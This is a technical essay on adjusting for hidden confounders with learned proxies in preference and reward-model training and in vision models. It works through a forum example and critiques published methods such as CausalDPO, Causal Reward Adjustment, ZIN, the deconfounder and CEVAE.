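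Adjusting for a variable that mainly predicts the treatment can also make the estimate worse. Zhang and Lee cite a 2017 result by Ding and colleagues on instrumental variables, which influence the treatment but have no other connection with the outcome. Under fairly general conditions, adjusting for one amplifies the bias from a hidden confounder. Suppose half the forum's writers are wordy, and write long replies to 95% of depth-seekers and 35% of other askers. The rest are terse, and write long replies to 65% of depth-seekers and 5% of other askers. Both kinds of asker are equally likely to get a wordy writer, so overall 80% of depth-seekers and 20% of other askers still get long replies. Adjusting for the writer's habit raises the estimate from 0.34 to 0.364. When a wordy writer sends a short reply, the asker almost certainly wanted a quick answer, so length predicts what the asker wanted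 better within each group of writers than it did overall. Adjusting for a clustering that picks up writing style could have this effect.

### Why more clusters may not help

The cluster labels come from the model's representation of the question, so they can't contain more information about U than the representation does, however many clusters there are. Using 200 clusters instead of two would help if the two-way split had discarded some of that information. If the wording leaves every asker's type 20% uncertain, splitting each cluster into a hundred gives smaller clusters with the same mixture, and the estimate stays at 0.276.

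In the forum example, depth-seekers are four times as likely as other askers to get a long reply and a quarter as likely to get a short one. Within any cluster, the odds that the asker wanted depth are 16 times higher for a long reply than for a short one. In the cluster where 80% of askers want depth, those odds are 16 to 1 for a long reply and 1 to 1 for a short one. The bias disappears only if the representation identifies every asker's type with certainty. Small clusters also weaken overlap. If 1,000 replies were split into 200 clusters of five, about 15% of the clusters would contain only long replies or only short ones.

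Adjusting for additional measurements helps if their errors are independent. If the developer had three clusterings, each 80% accurate with independent errors, adjusting for all three would give 0.196. *Causal Inference with Noisy and Missing Covariates via Matrix Factorization* (2018) analyses a linear version of this problem, in which the bias tends to zero as the measurements' combined signal about the confounder grows relative to the noise. Clusterings of the same hidden states are likely to share errors, which would reduce the benefit.

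A single proxy may be enough if it is precise. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), includes an experiment with three simulated tasks. In one, the best dose of a drug is 1 − U, where U is a patient's hidden sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The recorded doses come from a simulated prescriber with a biased estimate of U. The learner has a proxy that equals U on average, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Across the three tasks, policies that used the proxy earned an average reward of 0.712, compared with 0.432 for policies that ignored it. Using the proxy also reduced the average error in predicting a policy's reward from 0.39 to 0.20.

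The proxy worked because its noise was small. It would usually be within 0.1 of the true sensitivity, and if patients were spread evenly over the scale, it would put about 92% of them in the correct half. But a policy with the proxy can also give sensitive patients a lower dose, which is useful whether or not the records are confounded. The baseline has to treat all patients alike, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of removing confounding. Even the improved reward predictions had a correlation of only 0.17 with the actual rewards.

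### Correcting for known error rates

If the analyst knows how often W is wrong for each value of U, the forum's 0.10 is recoverable from the 80% cluster. Pearl adapts a method by Greenland and Lash that treats misclassification as a mixing of counts and reverses it. For any combination of length and rating, let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers of replies in the depth and quick-answer clusters. The depth cluster contains 80% of the real depth-seekers and 20% of the other askers, and the quick-answer cluster contains the rest. Solving these two equations gives

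number of real depth-seekers = (0.8·N₁ − 0.2·N₀) / 0.6

For long replies with good ratings, this is (0.8 × 264 − 0.2 × 96) / 0.6 = 320. For all long replies, it is (0.8 × 340 − 0.2 × 160) / 0.6 = 400. These are the original counts, though the analyst still doesn't know which individual askers wanted depth. Doing the same for short replies restores the rest of the original table, and the ordinary backdoor formula then gives 0.10. With more than two categories, the analyst inverts the matrix of probabilities P(W | U), which has no inverse if W carries no information about U.

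Pearl warns that the correction increases sampling error. With 1,000 replies, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.22, compared with about 0.03 to 0.17 if U had been recorded. He also warns that incorrect error rates bias the result, and in the forum the bias is severe. If the cluster is 80% accurate but the analyst assumes 90%, the corrected effect is 0.23. Assuming 75% gives −0.12, which has the wrong sign. The data rule out 70%, because the formula would then imply 57.5 good ratings among 25 short replies to depth-seekers, but they don't rule out 75%.

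When the error rates are uncertain, an analyst can repeat the correction over a plausible range of them. *Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to this type of problem. To narrow the range, the developer could ask a sample of askers what they wanted. Estimating the 80% to within two percentage points would take about 1,500 answers, more than the forum's whole dataset, and errors of that size would still leave the corrected effect anywhere between about 0.04 and 0.14. The survey would be worthwhile if the same error rates applied to a much larger collection of replies. If a survey isn't possible, a second proxy, as used by Chen and colleagues, can replace knowledge of the error rates under further conditions.

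## Checking what the learned clusters were computed from

The 80% cluster in the forum example worked well because it was computed from the question, which the asker wrote before anyone replied or gave a rating. Many published methods cluster a representation of the whole record, including the response and sometimes the verdict. The resulting label can be a noisy copy of the treatment or the outcome. Adjusting for it can leave the bias unchanged or produce a convincing estimate by accident.

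### Clusters that copy the reply or the rating

Suppose the developer clusters a model's hidden states for the forum's replies, and the clusters mostly separate long replies from short ones. The cluster label matches whether a reply is long or short 90% of the time and has no connection with what the asker wanted except through length.

| Cluster | Reply | Number of replies | Good ratings | Share good |
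|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Long" | Long | 450 | 324 | 0.72 |
| "Long" | Short | 50 | 19 | 0.38 |
| "Short" | Long | 50 | 36 | 0.72 |
| "Short" | Short | 450 | 171 | 0.38 |

Long replies do better by 0.34 in both clusters, so the adjusted estimate equals the raw one. Once reply length is known, the label adds no information about the asker, so grouping by it cannot separate generous raters from strict ones. The adjustment also widens the 95% confidence interval from about 0.28–0.40 to about 0.24–0.44, because two of the cells have only 50 replies. If the label matched length perfectly, those cells would be empty and overlap would fail.

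A real reply would probably contain other traces of what the asker wanted, because the writer could see it. Adjusting for clusters that captured these traces might remove some of the bias. But if one of the traces were a mediator, such as a worked example, the adjustment would also remove part of the effect of length.

Now suppose the label matches the rating 90% of the time, whatever the reply's length. This could happen if the hidden states came from a model trained to predict ratings.

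| Cluster | Reply | Number of replies | Good ratings | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | Long | 338 | 324 | 0.959 |
| "Good" | Short | 202 | 171 | 0.847 |
| "Poor" | Long | 162 | 36 | 0.222 |
| "Poor" | Short | 298 | 19 | 0.064 |

The difference between long and short replies is 0.112 in the first cluster and 0.158 in the second, with an average of 0.133 weighted by cluster size. This looks like a success, since even a genuine proxy for U that was right 95% of the time gave 0.164.

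Yet the calculation used only length and rating, with no other information about the askers. Sorting replies by rating reduces the variation in ratings within each cluster, which shrinks any difference in ratings between long and short replies, including a real one. In the alternative forum where U doesn't affect ratings and the true effect of length is 0.34, the records look the same, so the adjustment again gives 0.133.

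The problem would be visible if a coin toss decided the length of each reply. The raw difference would then be the correct 0.10, and adjusting for a label with the same leak would reduce it to 0.036.

In the original forum, the estimate depends on how strongly the label leaks. It is 0.228 when the label has 80% agreement with the rating, 0.072 at 95% and 0 at 100%. At 93% it is 0.098, which coincidentally is almost exactly the true effect.

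The backdoor criterion rules out both labels because both are descendants of the treatment. To find such a label, a developer has to trace everything that shaped it. The obvious place to look is the text the encoder reads, but ratings can also enter through the encoder's training or the rule for selecting clusters or features.

### Confounder dictionaries in image models

Computer vision researchers adjusted for learned features before preference-training researchers did. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, trained a network to predict which objects appear near a given object in a photograph. Two objects may appear together only because the same kind of room contains both. The researchers couldn't list every such setting, so they used a fixed "confounder dictionary" containing the average feature vector for each object category in the dataset, such as the 80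 in MS-COCO.

They warned that some entries might be colliders and discarded training examples where a separate model found strong signs of this. However, their network weights each entry using the features of the neighbouring object, whose category is the outcome the network has to predict.

Later methods built the dictionary by clustering. In *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how to recognise the emotions of people in photographs. Most training images with greenery in the background were labelled with positive emotions, so a model could learn to infer happiness from greenery. To represent the background, Yang and colleagues masked the person in each training image and passed the rest through a network trained to recognise places. They then used K-means to divide the resulting vectors into a chosen number of groups around their averages,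 and used each group's average as a dictionary entry.

Masking keeps the person's appearance out of the clusters, and the place-recognition network was not trained on the emotion labels. On the EMOTIC dataset, the dictionary raised one model's mean average precision, a measure of accuracy across emotions, from 27.9% to 30.9% with masking and to 29.9% without it. Masking makes sense if the treatment is the person's appearance, but in Yang and colleagues' causal graph, the treatment is the whole image, including the background.

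IBMIL, a method for pathology slides, uses the outcome much earlier. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Interventional Bag Multi-Instance Learning On Whole-Slide Pathological Images* to stop models from diagnosing cancer by the colour of the stain. A digitised slide is so large that models cut it into thousands of patches and combine the patch features into one vector. IBMIL first trains the combining network to predict the diagnosis, then runs K-means on the slide vectors from that network. The training pushes the vectors to separate diseased slides from healthy ones, so the clusters may separate them too.

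Lin and colleagues compared IBMIL with a version that clustered the slides of each diagnosis separately, and saw no obvious difference in performance. One reason they suggested was that the vectors were "already separable by classes". A dictionary built from simple averages or maxima of the patch features, which required no training on diagnoses, also performed about as well. That version removes one route for the leak, but the clusters still come from the slide being classified. Lin and colleagues justified the clusters as partly observed effects of the hidden confounder, citing a 2019 paper by D'Amour that warns of cases where adjusting for inferred confounders fails.

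In *The Role of Graph-based MIL and Interventional Training*, Pereira, Verdelho and colleagues (2025) applied IBMIL's procedure to several models, including some that represent a slide as a graph of neighbouring patches. In one graph model, the clusters matched the diagnosis exactly, with only normal slides in the first and only tumour slides in the second. A real adjustment for these clusters would show no effect of the slide's content on the diagnosis, just as the forum estimate falls to 0 at 100% agreement.

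Pereira and colleagues instead interpret the separation as a sign that the graph model had already learned to ignore irrelevant visual patterns. The procedure lowered this model's balanced accuracy only slightly, from 0.901 to 0.892 on one dataset and from 0.814 to 0.811 on another. It also lowered most of the other graph models' scores, while a simpler model without a graph improved from 0.726 to 0.894 on the first dataset.

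Accuracy didn't collapse because the procedure never compares cases within a cluster. Both IBMIL and the emotion method replace the backdoor sum with a single pass through a network, which in simplified form receives two inputs:

b and Σₖ αₖ(b) · P(cₖ) · cₖ

Here b is the image's feature vector, the cₖ are the dictionary entries, and the αₖ(b) are attention weights computed from b. Once the dictionary is fixed, b determines the second input. With unlimited data, a flexible network trained on both inputs in the usual way would therefore learn P(Y | b), just as it would from b alone. CDPO's random tags led to a similar result.

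The backdoor formula depends on the weights P(cₖ). IBMIL sets them all to 1/K, where K is the number of clusters. Yang and colleagues used each cluster's share of the training images, but when they removed these weights, precision on EMOTIC fell only from 30.88% to 30.63%. A dictionary of random vectors reached only 26.56%, so the dictionary's content mattered for precision. This may be because scene features help predict emotions, whether or not they remove confounding.

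Newer dictionaries differ in what they are built from. *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that answers questions about images and builds its dictionary from randomly selected correct answers in the training set, so the dictionary is computed from the outcome.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention*, used recorded attributes to predict personality from video. Their visual and audio dictionaries have an entry for each combination of race, gender and age. These attributes precede both the video and the personality score, as an adjustment variable should. But the model mixes entries by attention to the video's features instead of looking up the speaker's recorded group, so the adjustment again depends on the treatment.

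### CausalDPO

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* introduces CausalDPO (unrelated to CDPO), which uses clustering in preference training. The method trains a language model to recommend items such as films and books. Each record contains a prompt with the user's history, an item the user liked, and a randomly sampled item treated as rejected. The hidden confounder is the environment, which includes factors such as the season and what the platform promotes. During COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, demand for fitness equipment and medical supplies rose together, and a model might learn that people who want one also want the other.

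Each training step proceeds as follows.

1. The language model processes a batch of records, and a linear map turns each hidden state h into a shorter vector z = Wh + b.
2. DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and sets outliers aside, groups the batch's vectors into clusters. The number of clusters depends on the batch.
3. Each record receives a degree of membership in every cluster, pₖ = exp(−Dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Dⱼ), where Dₖ is the distance from z to the centre of cluster k.
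4. The average membership over the batch serves as an estimate of each cluster's prior probability.
5. The model's parameters change so as to reduce the DPO loss plus λ times a penalty. The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It compares the model's outputs for the chosen items across clusters.

As described, the method computes the hidden states from the prompt, the chosen item and the rejected item, in that order. The outcome in preference data is which item the user chose, so a representation that preserves the order contains the outcome. Shuffling the items would not fully hide the outcome, because the rejected item is a random draw from the catalogue and the more popular item is usually the one the user liked.

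In the algorithm listing, the hidden states instead come from the prompt alone. That would be much safer, but the outcome can still influence the clusters because the linear map and the language model are trained together on a loss that includes the preferences.

The clusters also don't persist across batches. DBSCAN starts afresh with each batch, so the second cluster in one batch may be unrelated to the second cluster in the next. The backdoor formula requires the preference probabilities within each level of a stable variable, and a label whose meaning changes from batch to batch can't provide them.

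The memberships can also become nearly uninformative. For example, a record at distances of 0.1 and 0.3 from two centres belongs 55% to one cluster and 45% to the other. If the penalty weights records by these memberships, the linear map could reduce the penalty just by shrinking all the distances, without changing the recommendations.

The most important gap is that the paper derives the backdoor formula for the environment, but its loss omits both the formula's sum and the estimated prior. The loss instead includes an invariance penalty, which penalizes the model when its outputs differ between clusters.

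The penalty and the backdoor formula can give different answers even with perfect clusters. Suppose the forum's developer knows U exactly and fits a model that gives one score to all long replies and another to all short ones. Among the well-rated replies, 82% are long when the asker wanted depth and 25% are long when the asker wanted a quick answer. The scores can have the same distribution in both groups only if long and short replies get the same score. A large λ therefore pushes the estimated effect of length towards 0, while λ = 0 leaves it at 0.34. Some value in between would give 0.10, but the penalty provides no way to identify that value. The backdoor formula gives 0.10 directly.

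In the paper's notation, the penalty compares outputs under the intervention do(x), which would hold the input fixed across clusters, but the algorithm never performs this intervention.

CausalDPO reportedly outperformed competing methods on data that differ from the training data. The hit rate is the share of test cases in which the right item is among the model's top ten. On Yelp reviews with a shift in item popularity, CausalDPO's hit rate was 1.53%, against 1.02% for the best competing method. The rates were 0.61% and 0.55% on later MovieLens ratings, and 0.64% and 0.59% on Book-Crossing with a simulated change in which books users see. The reported average improvement over four test settings and metrics is 17.17%. CausalDPO also led slightly on test data without a shift, where relying on the raw association should have helped.

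Clustering does not account for most of CausalDPO's lead on Yelp. The hit rate was still 1.47% after supervised fine-tuning alone, without the preference stage and its penalty. The preference stage contributed more on Book-Crossing, where the hit rate without it was 0.52%.

The paper also argues that updating the clusters during training and using soft memberships bring them closer to the true confounder, and that the penalty makes the model more robust even if the clusters don't match it. As evidence, it shows that clusters on Yelp correspond to levels of item popularity and clusters on MovieLens to periods of time.

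These patterns are weaker evidence than they seem. Popularity is a property of the chosen item, so clusters of hidden states that include that item could reflect popularity even if the environment had no influence on the user, just as the forum clusters reflected the reply's length. The periods could come from the user's history, since the titles a person has watched indicate roughly when the record was made. That would be a better source, but time is only one part of the environment, and matching it does not show that the clusters capture the rest.

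### Causal Reward Adjustment

Other methods look for the confounder among a reward model's internal features. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution so that a search procedure can keep the most promising attempts. These models sometimes give high scores to wrong steps, such as 0.973 for a step with the impossible constraint 5 ≤ x ≤ −5. The proposed explanation is that stock phrases, step length and similar features influence both how a solution is written and how annotators label it.

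To find these features, Song and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the reward model's activations. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation vector h into a list of feature strengths, z = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list is eight times as long as h. The training loss penalises errors in reconstructing h from the list and also penalises large strengths, so only some features are active at a time. The training corpus contained over 190,000 steps from 18,000 solutions.

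They then labelled a step 1 if it was wrong but had a high score, and 0 otherwise. For each feature they computed

t = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

where μ is the feature's average strength in a group, s² its variance and n the number of steps. They selected features with t above 4 or below −4.

To adjust a score, the method divides the selected feature's observed strengths into bins and records the share of steps in each. It then sets the feature to the midpoint of each bin in turn, reconstructs the activation, and runs the rest of the reward model. The adjusted score is the average of the resulting scores, weighted by each bin's share of steps.

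Song and colleagues tested the method with three solution-writing models and two reward models. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of school problems. Editing the selected features lowered the scores of the wrong but high-scoring steps by about 0.04 on average and had little effect on other steps. For comparison, they also edited random features, which had little effect on either group.

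The averaging resembles the backdoor formula, but the formula does not apply here. The treatment is the full text of the solution, and the feature's strength is computed from that text. A given text has only one strength, whereas the formula needs labels for the same text at every strength. Overlap therefore fails for every text, and more data would not help. A writer's habits could be a genuine common cause, but the measured strength comes after the text, in the order habits → text → strength. (For a narrower treatment such as length alone, another feature of the text could be a legitimate adjustment variable.)

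The method fills in the missing labels with the reward model's own outputs, even though those are the outputs it is meant to correct. It computes the average score the reward model would give if one internal feature took typical values instead of its actual value. If the score has the form s(x) + w·z, where z is the feature's strength and s(x) doesn't depend on the feature, the result is s(x) plus w times the average strength. The feature then adds the same amount to every text's score and no longer affects the ranking.

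In the forum, a reward model that had learned the raw association would score replies as 0.38 + 0.34·A. If the selected feature were length, the method would give every reply a score of 0.38 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.55. The estimated effect of length would fall from 0.34 to 0, although the true effect is 0.10.

Removing a feature's influence can still be useful. The correctness of a mathematical step doesn't depend on its phrasing, so zero is a sensible target for the effect of style. But the developer needs to be sure that the selected features represent style, which the t-test cannot establish. Every step in the first group is wrong by definition, so a feature that responds to a real type of error could pass the test. The rule also accepts features that are stronger in the other group, which might be signs of good reasoning. With 10,000 steps in each group, a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations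 would be enough to pass.

The labels themselves may be unreliable. Song and colleagues give two more solutions as examples of wrong steps with high scores, but both are correct as printed. In one, the roots of 8x³ + 4ax² + 2bx + a = 0 have a product of 32. The solution correctly sets −a/8 equal to 32 and finds a = −256, while the commentary describes a missing minus sign and a final answer of 256. Two examples are too few to judge the rest of the labels, but if such mistakes were common, the test would select features of correct steps that deserved their high scores.

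The comparison with random features shows that the selected features influence the scores of the labelled steps. Many random features may have no influence on the score, so a harder test would use features that affect it just as strongly as the selected ones but failed the t-test. Passing that test would still not show that the selected features reflect a confounder, which must also have influenced the labels used to train the reward model. Math-Shepherd, one of the two reward models, learned from automatic labels, which depend on whether another model can reach the right answer from a given step. Stock phrases could confound those labels only if they affected that model's chances of solving the problem, which Song and colleagues did not test.

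## Why a latent variable learned from the data need not be the confounder

Suppose the forum's developer avoids the leaks and clusters only the questions. The clusters will reflect some difference among the questions, but it could be their topic or the asker's command of English rather than whether the asker wants depth. More elaborate methods fit a model to all the recorded variables and infer a hidden one that is intended to be the confounder. Nobody can tell from the records alone whether it is, so any guarantee has to come from assumptions about the hidden variable.

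### Two explanations for the same data

Some methods divide a dataset into groups, often called environments, and keep only the features that have the same relation to the label in every group. This relies on the assumption that a direct cause of the label has the same influence in every group, while accidental patterns vary. If nobody recorded the groups, some methods infer them, as CausalDPO does with its clusters. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone are not enough for this to work.

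Their example has two features, X₁ and X₂, and a label Y, each of which is 0 or 1. Two different processes could have produced the data:

- X₁ causes Y, which agrees with it 75% of the time. X₂ is a later copy of Y, accurate 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
- X₂ causes Y, which agrees with it 85% of the time. X₁ is a later copy of Y, accurate 80% of the time in one half of the data and 70% in the other.

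Both features agree with the label in 63.75% of all records under either process (0.75 × 0.85 in the first, 0.85 × 0.75 in the second). Under both processes, only X₁ agrees in 11.25% of records, only X₂ in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. No calculation can therefore tell the processes apart without knowing which half each record came from. Someone who knew this could tell them apart, because only the causal feature agrees with the label equally often in both halves.

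The theorem extends this to any such mixture of environments. There is always another process that gives the same distribution of features and labels but makes at least one of the accidental features a cause.

Lin, Tan and colleagues turned the example into two sets of coloured digits. In CMNIST, the label depends on the digit's shape and the colour is accidental. In MCOLOR, the roles are reversed. The accidental feature matches the label in only 10% of the test images, so a model that relies on it does very badly.

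| Method | Test accuracy on CMNIST | Test accuracy on MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers the groups | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, given the true groups | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the causal feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL first trains an ordinary model and assumes that this model has learned the accidental feature. Colour is the better predictor in both training sets, so the ordinary model relies on colour and EIIL uses shape instead. This is the wrong choice for MCOLOR, because colour is the accidental feature only in CMNIST. A developer who tested EIIL only on CMNIST would have concluded that it could discover the groups by itself.

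A pretrained language model contains information from outside the preference data, so the theorem does not rule out that clusters of its hidden states match the confounder. But a developer needs a reason from outside that data to believe they match.

### Conditions on the extra information

ZIN, the remedy that Lin, Tan and colleagues propose, needs an additional recorded variable, such as the time or place of each record. It learns to sort records into K groups using only this variable, and trains a predictor to minimise

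R + λ · Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ*)

Here R is the predictor's overall loss, Rₖ is its loss in group k, and Rₖ* is the loss of a classifier fitted to that group alone. The second term is large if the predictor uses a feature whose relation to the label differs between groups. The sorting function is trained to maximize this term so that it exposes such features.

The method identifies the causal features under two conditions. H(Y | ·) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once certain variables are known.

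1. However the extra variable sorts the records, H(Y | causal features, group) = H(Y | causal features).
2. For every accidental feature, some way of sorting the records makes H(Y | feature, group) smaller than H(Y | feature).

Lin, Tan and colleagues proved that these conditions are necessary and sufficient when the model selects among separate features and some further technical assumptions hold. A grouping that can encode the label violates the first condition, as does EIIL's practice of giving every record its own weights.

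Their experiments support the need for suitable extra information. One task was to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. ZIN's accuracy on the worst test group rose from 47.6% with one extra annotation, such as whether the person looked young, to 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation reached 75.0% when given gender itself. In another task, classifying land cover in Africa from satellite data, ZIN did better with location (66.1%) than with climate (62.5%). They attribute this to climate helping to predict land cover directly, which violates the first condition.

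The forum's confounder also violates this condition, because the asker's type directly affects the rating. With a perfect record of that type, ZIN would still penalise length even though length has a real effect, as CausalDPO would. ZIN is suited only to circumstances that change which features accompany the label without changing the label itself.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, found the same obstacle for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. In their example, the causal part of a graph disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the accidental part disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the environments are pooled, both parts disagree 20% of the time and are interchangeable. Generating artificial environments by recombining parts of graphs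 can make matters worse, because if the model has confused the two parts, recombination keeps the accidental pattern and destroys the causal one.

Their own method, GALA, doesn't need an extra variable. It assumes that the relation between each accidental part and the label varies across the training environments, and that the causal and accidental parts are not equally predictive in any of them. They write that the second assumption resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*, but it isn't enough on its own. Colour is the stronger predictor in both halves of the data under either process, so both processes satisfy GALA's assumptions and still produce identical data. GALA also needs an assistant model that is sensitive to the accidental part, and choosing one requires some idea of which part that is.

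### The deconfounder dispute

A hidden variable might be easier to detect if it influences many features at once. Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, built a method called the deconfounder on this idea. In their example, a film producer wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder because certain actors are cast in action films, which also tend to earn more than comedies. Even if nobody recorded the genre, the data show which actors tend to appear together.

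The method has three steps. The analyst first fits a factor model, which gives each film a hidden variable Z and treats the actors as joining the cast independently once Z is fixed:

P(a₁, …, aₘ | z) = P(a₁ | z) × … × P(aₘ | z)

The analyst then estimates Z for each film from its cast and adjusts for the estimate as a substitute for the confounder. Wang and Blei consider this approach checkable because the analyst can test how well the factor model describes the casts. They also assume that no hidden variable affects both revenue and the casting of only one actor, but the analyst cannot confirm this assumption from the data.

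On the forum, the treatments might be length, headings, links and worked examples. If writers give depth-seekers more of all four, the treatments will be correlated, and a factor model could estimate the asker's type from them.

D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, proved that even if the factor model is exactly right, the treatment effects are not identified unless there is no confounding or the analyst restricts how the outcome depends on the treatments and the confounder.

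The forum example shows why. Suppose the analyst has learned that 80% of long replies and 20% of short ones went to depth-seekers. The records also show that 72% of long replies got good ratings, but not how many of those ratings came from depth-seekers. At one extreme, 90% of the depth-seekers and none of the other askers rated their long replies as good. Giving everyone a long reply would then produce 45% good ratings. At the other extreme, 65% of the depth-seekers and all the other askers rated their long replies as good, and giving everyone a long reply would produce 82.5% good ratings. By the same reasoning, giving everyone a short reply would produce between 24% and 61% good ratings. The effect of length could therefore be anything from −0.16 to 0.59.

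More features would reveal the asker's type more precisely, but they would destroy overlap. Suppose writers choose among ten features, using each one independently for 80% of depth-seekers and 20% of other askers. The odds that a reply with all ten went to a depth-seeker are then about a million to one, so the data contain almost no evidence of how other askers would rate such a reply. If 80% of these replies get good ratings, the share of good ratings if everybody received one could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. This range is wider than before, although the asker's type is now almost certain.

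D'Amour (2019), in *Comment*, explains that if the treatments measure the confounder imprecisely, its relation to the outcome remains ambiguous, but if they determine it completely, each set of treatments occurs with only one value of the confounder. Causal Reward Adjustment lacks overlap for this second reason.

The ambiguity can also make an estimate depend on a minor technical choice. In a simulation with six treatments and 15,000 records, D'Amour could move the estimate anywhere in the range the data allowed by adding a weak penalty to the fitting procedure. After he added two proxies for the confounder, the penalty had very little influence.

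Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, objected to the premise itself, because a variable that makes the treatments independent of one another need not make them independent of how people would respond. They gave a simple case in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020). In a version of that case for the forum, half the replies have headings and half have links, independently of each other. The askers who would rate generously are those whose replies have exactly one of these features. Since the features are already independent, an unrelated coin toss meets the requirement for a substitute confounder. Yet an asker's generosity can be determined from the two features together, and adjusting for the coin toss removes none of this confounding.

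Ogburn and colleagues also warned that a substitute might include mediators or colliders. They accepted that such methods can work when the same structure underlies all the treatments and the outcome, as shared ancestry does in genetic studies.

In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes: A Reply to Ogburn et al.* (2019), Wang and Blei denied that their theory had foundational errors. The theory requires the treatments to determine the substitute confounder exactly, which can happen as the number of treatments grows. They argued that such a substitute cannot contain mediators or colliders. They agreed that the confounding is then "effectively observed", and regarded this as the basis of the method. In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020), they restated their assumptions and showed that the counterexamples violate them. For instance, the coin toss is not a function of the treatments.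 They also acknowledged that a substitute fully determined by the treatments violates overlap for the complete set of treatments, so their identification theorems need further assumptions.

In an April 2020 update to their counterexamples, Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the restated assumptions are enough to control for confounding, but pointed out that these assumptions leave parts of the adjustment undefined. If Z is a function of the treatments, each set of treatments has only one value of Z. The average outcome for those treatments at any other value of Z is undefined, just as it would be for A = 1 and A² = 10.

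Imai and Jiang (2019) likewise concluded in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* that the deconfounder needs additional restrictions. One of Wang and Blei's theorems assumes that the confounder is a cluster label and that the treatments have the same effects in every cluster. Ogburn and colleagues consider that theorem largely correct, but a developer would need a good reason to believe its assumptions.

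A second route is to estimate the effects of only some treatments and use the others to infer the confounder. The forum's analyst could infer the asker's type from headings and links, then compare long and short replies that share the same headings and links. This works if those features determine the type and the replies that share them include both long and short ones. *Multiple Causes* (2019) develops a related idea, using some causes as proxies to identify the effects of others.

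### CEVAE and the test of it

*Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos, Shalit and colleagues, 2017) also uses proxies. In its model, CEVAE (causal effect variational autoencoder), a neural network called the encoder estimates a distribution for a hidden variable z, which is meant to capture the confounder. It does this from the proxies x, the treatment t and the outcome y, rather than from the treatments alone. Other networks reconstruct the data from z through p(x | z), p(t | z) and p(y | z, t). Training favours accurate reconstructions and keeps the estimated distribution of z close to a standard normal, p(z). CEVAE then estimates the effect with the backdoor formula, adjusting for z.

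The encoder takes the outcome as an input, but this does not cause the leak that affected the forum's clusters, because the formula averages over p(z) and does not sort records by their inferred values of z. CEVAE was competitive on standard benchmarks and more robust to hidden confounding in several tests. Louizos, Shalit and colleagues also proved that the estimated effect is correct if the model recovers the joint distribution of z and the recorded variables.

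Rissanen and Marttinen point out in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (2021) that this condition cannot hold in general, because different hidden variables can account for the same records. So they asked whether CEVAE at least finds the right effect, starting with data where an exact method is known to succeed.

When relationships are linear and variables are normally distributed, a linear CEVAE with a one-dimensional latent variable z provably gives the correct effect if it has unlimited data and training finds the best solution. A much larger neural version also approached the correct effect in experiments. But a linear version with one unnecessary latent dimension sometimes gave the wrong effect, and the training objective couldn't reveal the error because its value was indistinguishable from that of a correct model.

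When every variable was binary, CEVAE's estimates were reasonable but did not approach the true effect as the sample grew, whereas those from an analytical method using the same two proxies did. The cause was CEVAE's assumption that the confounder is normally distributed. A version with a binary z could recover the correct effect, though on some datasets training got stuck at a poor solution. The forum's confounder is binary, but a developer who had never seen it would not know to choose the binary version.

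Rissanen and Marttinen also added a proxy that was mostly irrelevant noise, and a CEVAE with a one-dimensional z then estimated the wrong effect. Adding a second dimension fixed this, although the extra dimension had been a risk in the simpler experiment. They describe how proxies correlated for reasons other than the confounder can lead the model to adjust for the proxies themselves. A language model's hidden states are likely to contain both irrelevant noise and correlations of this kind. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) reports that CEVAE could not reliably recover the hidden confounder even on a relatively simple synthetic dataset.

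### A guarantee for removing a bias

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove when a method can recover the hidden variables it needs. They assume a text is an invertible function of hidden variables, so the text fully determines them. A recorded surrogate S represents a known bias, such as length. They call the hidden variables that depend on S spurious and those independent of it bias-free. Their method, CARD, uses a variational autoencoder to separate the two sets, then trains a reward model only on the bias-free set.

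By the first theorem, CARD can recover the information in the bias-free set, though perhaps in different coordinates. The theorem requires the probability of every event involving the spurious variables to change with S. Ng and colleagues say that two values of S can be enough, but this is doubtful. Suppose a spurious variable has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for one value of S and on 1 for the other. It has a 34% chance of falling between 0 and 1 in both cases, which violates the requirement. Such events always exist when the spurious variables are continuous and S has finitely many values.

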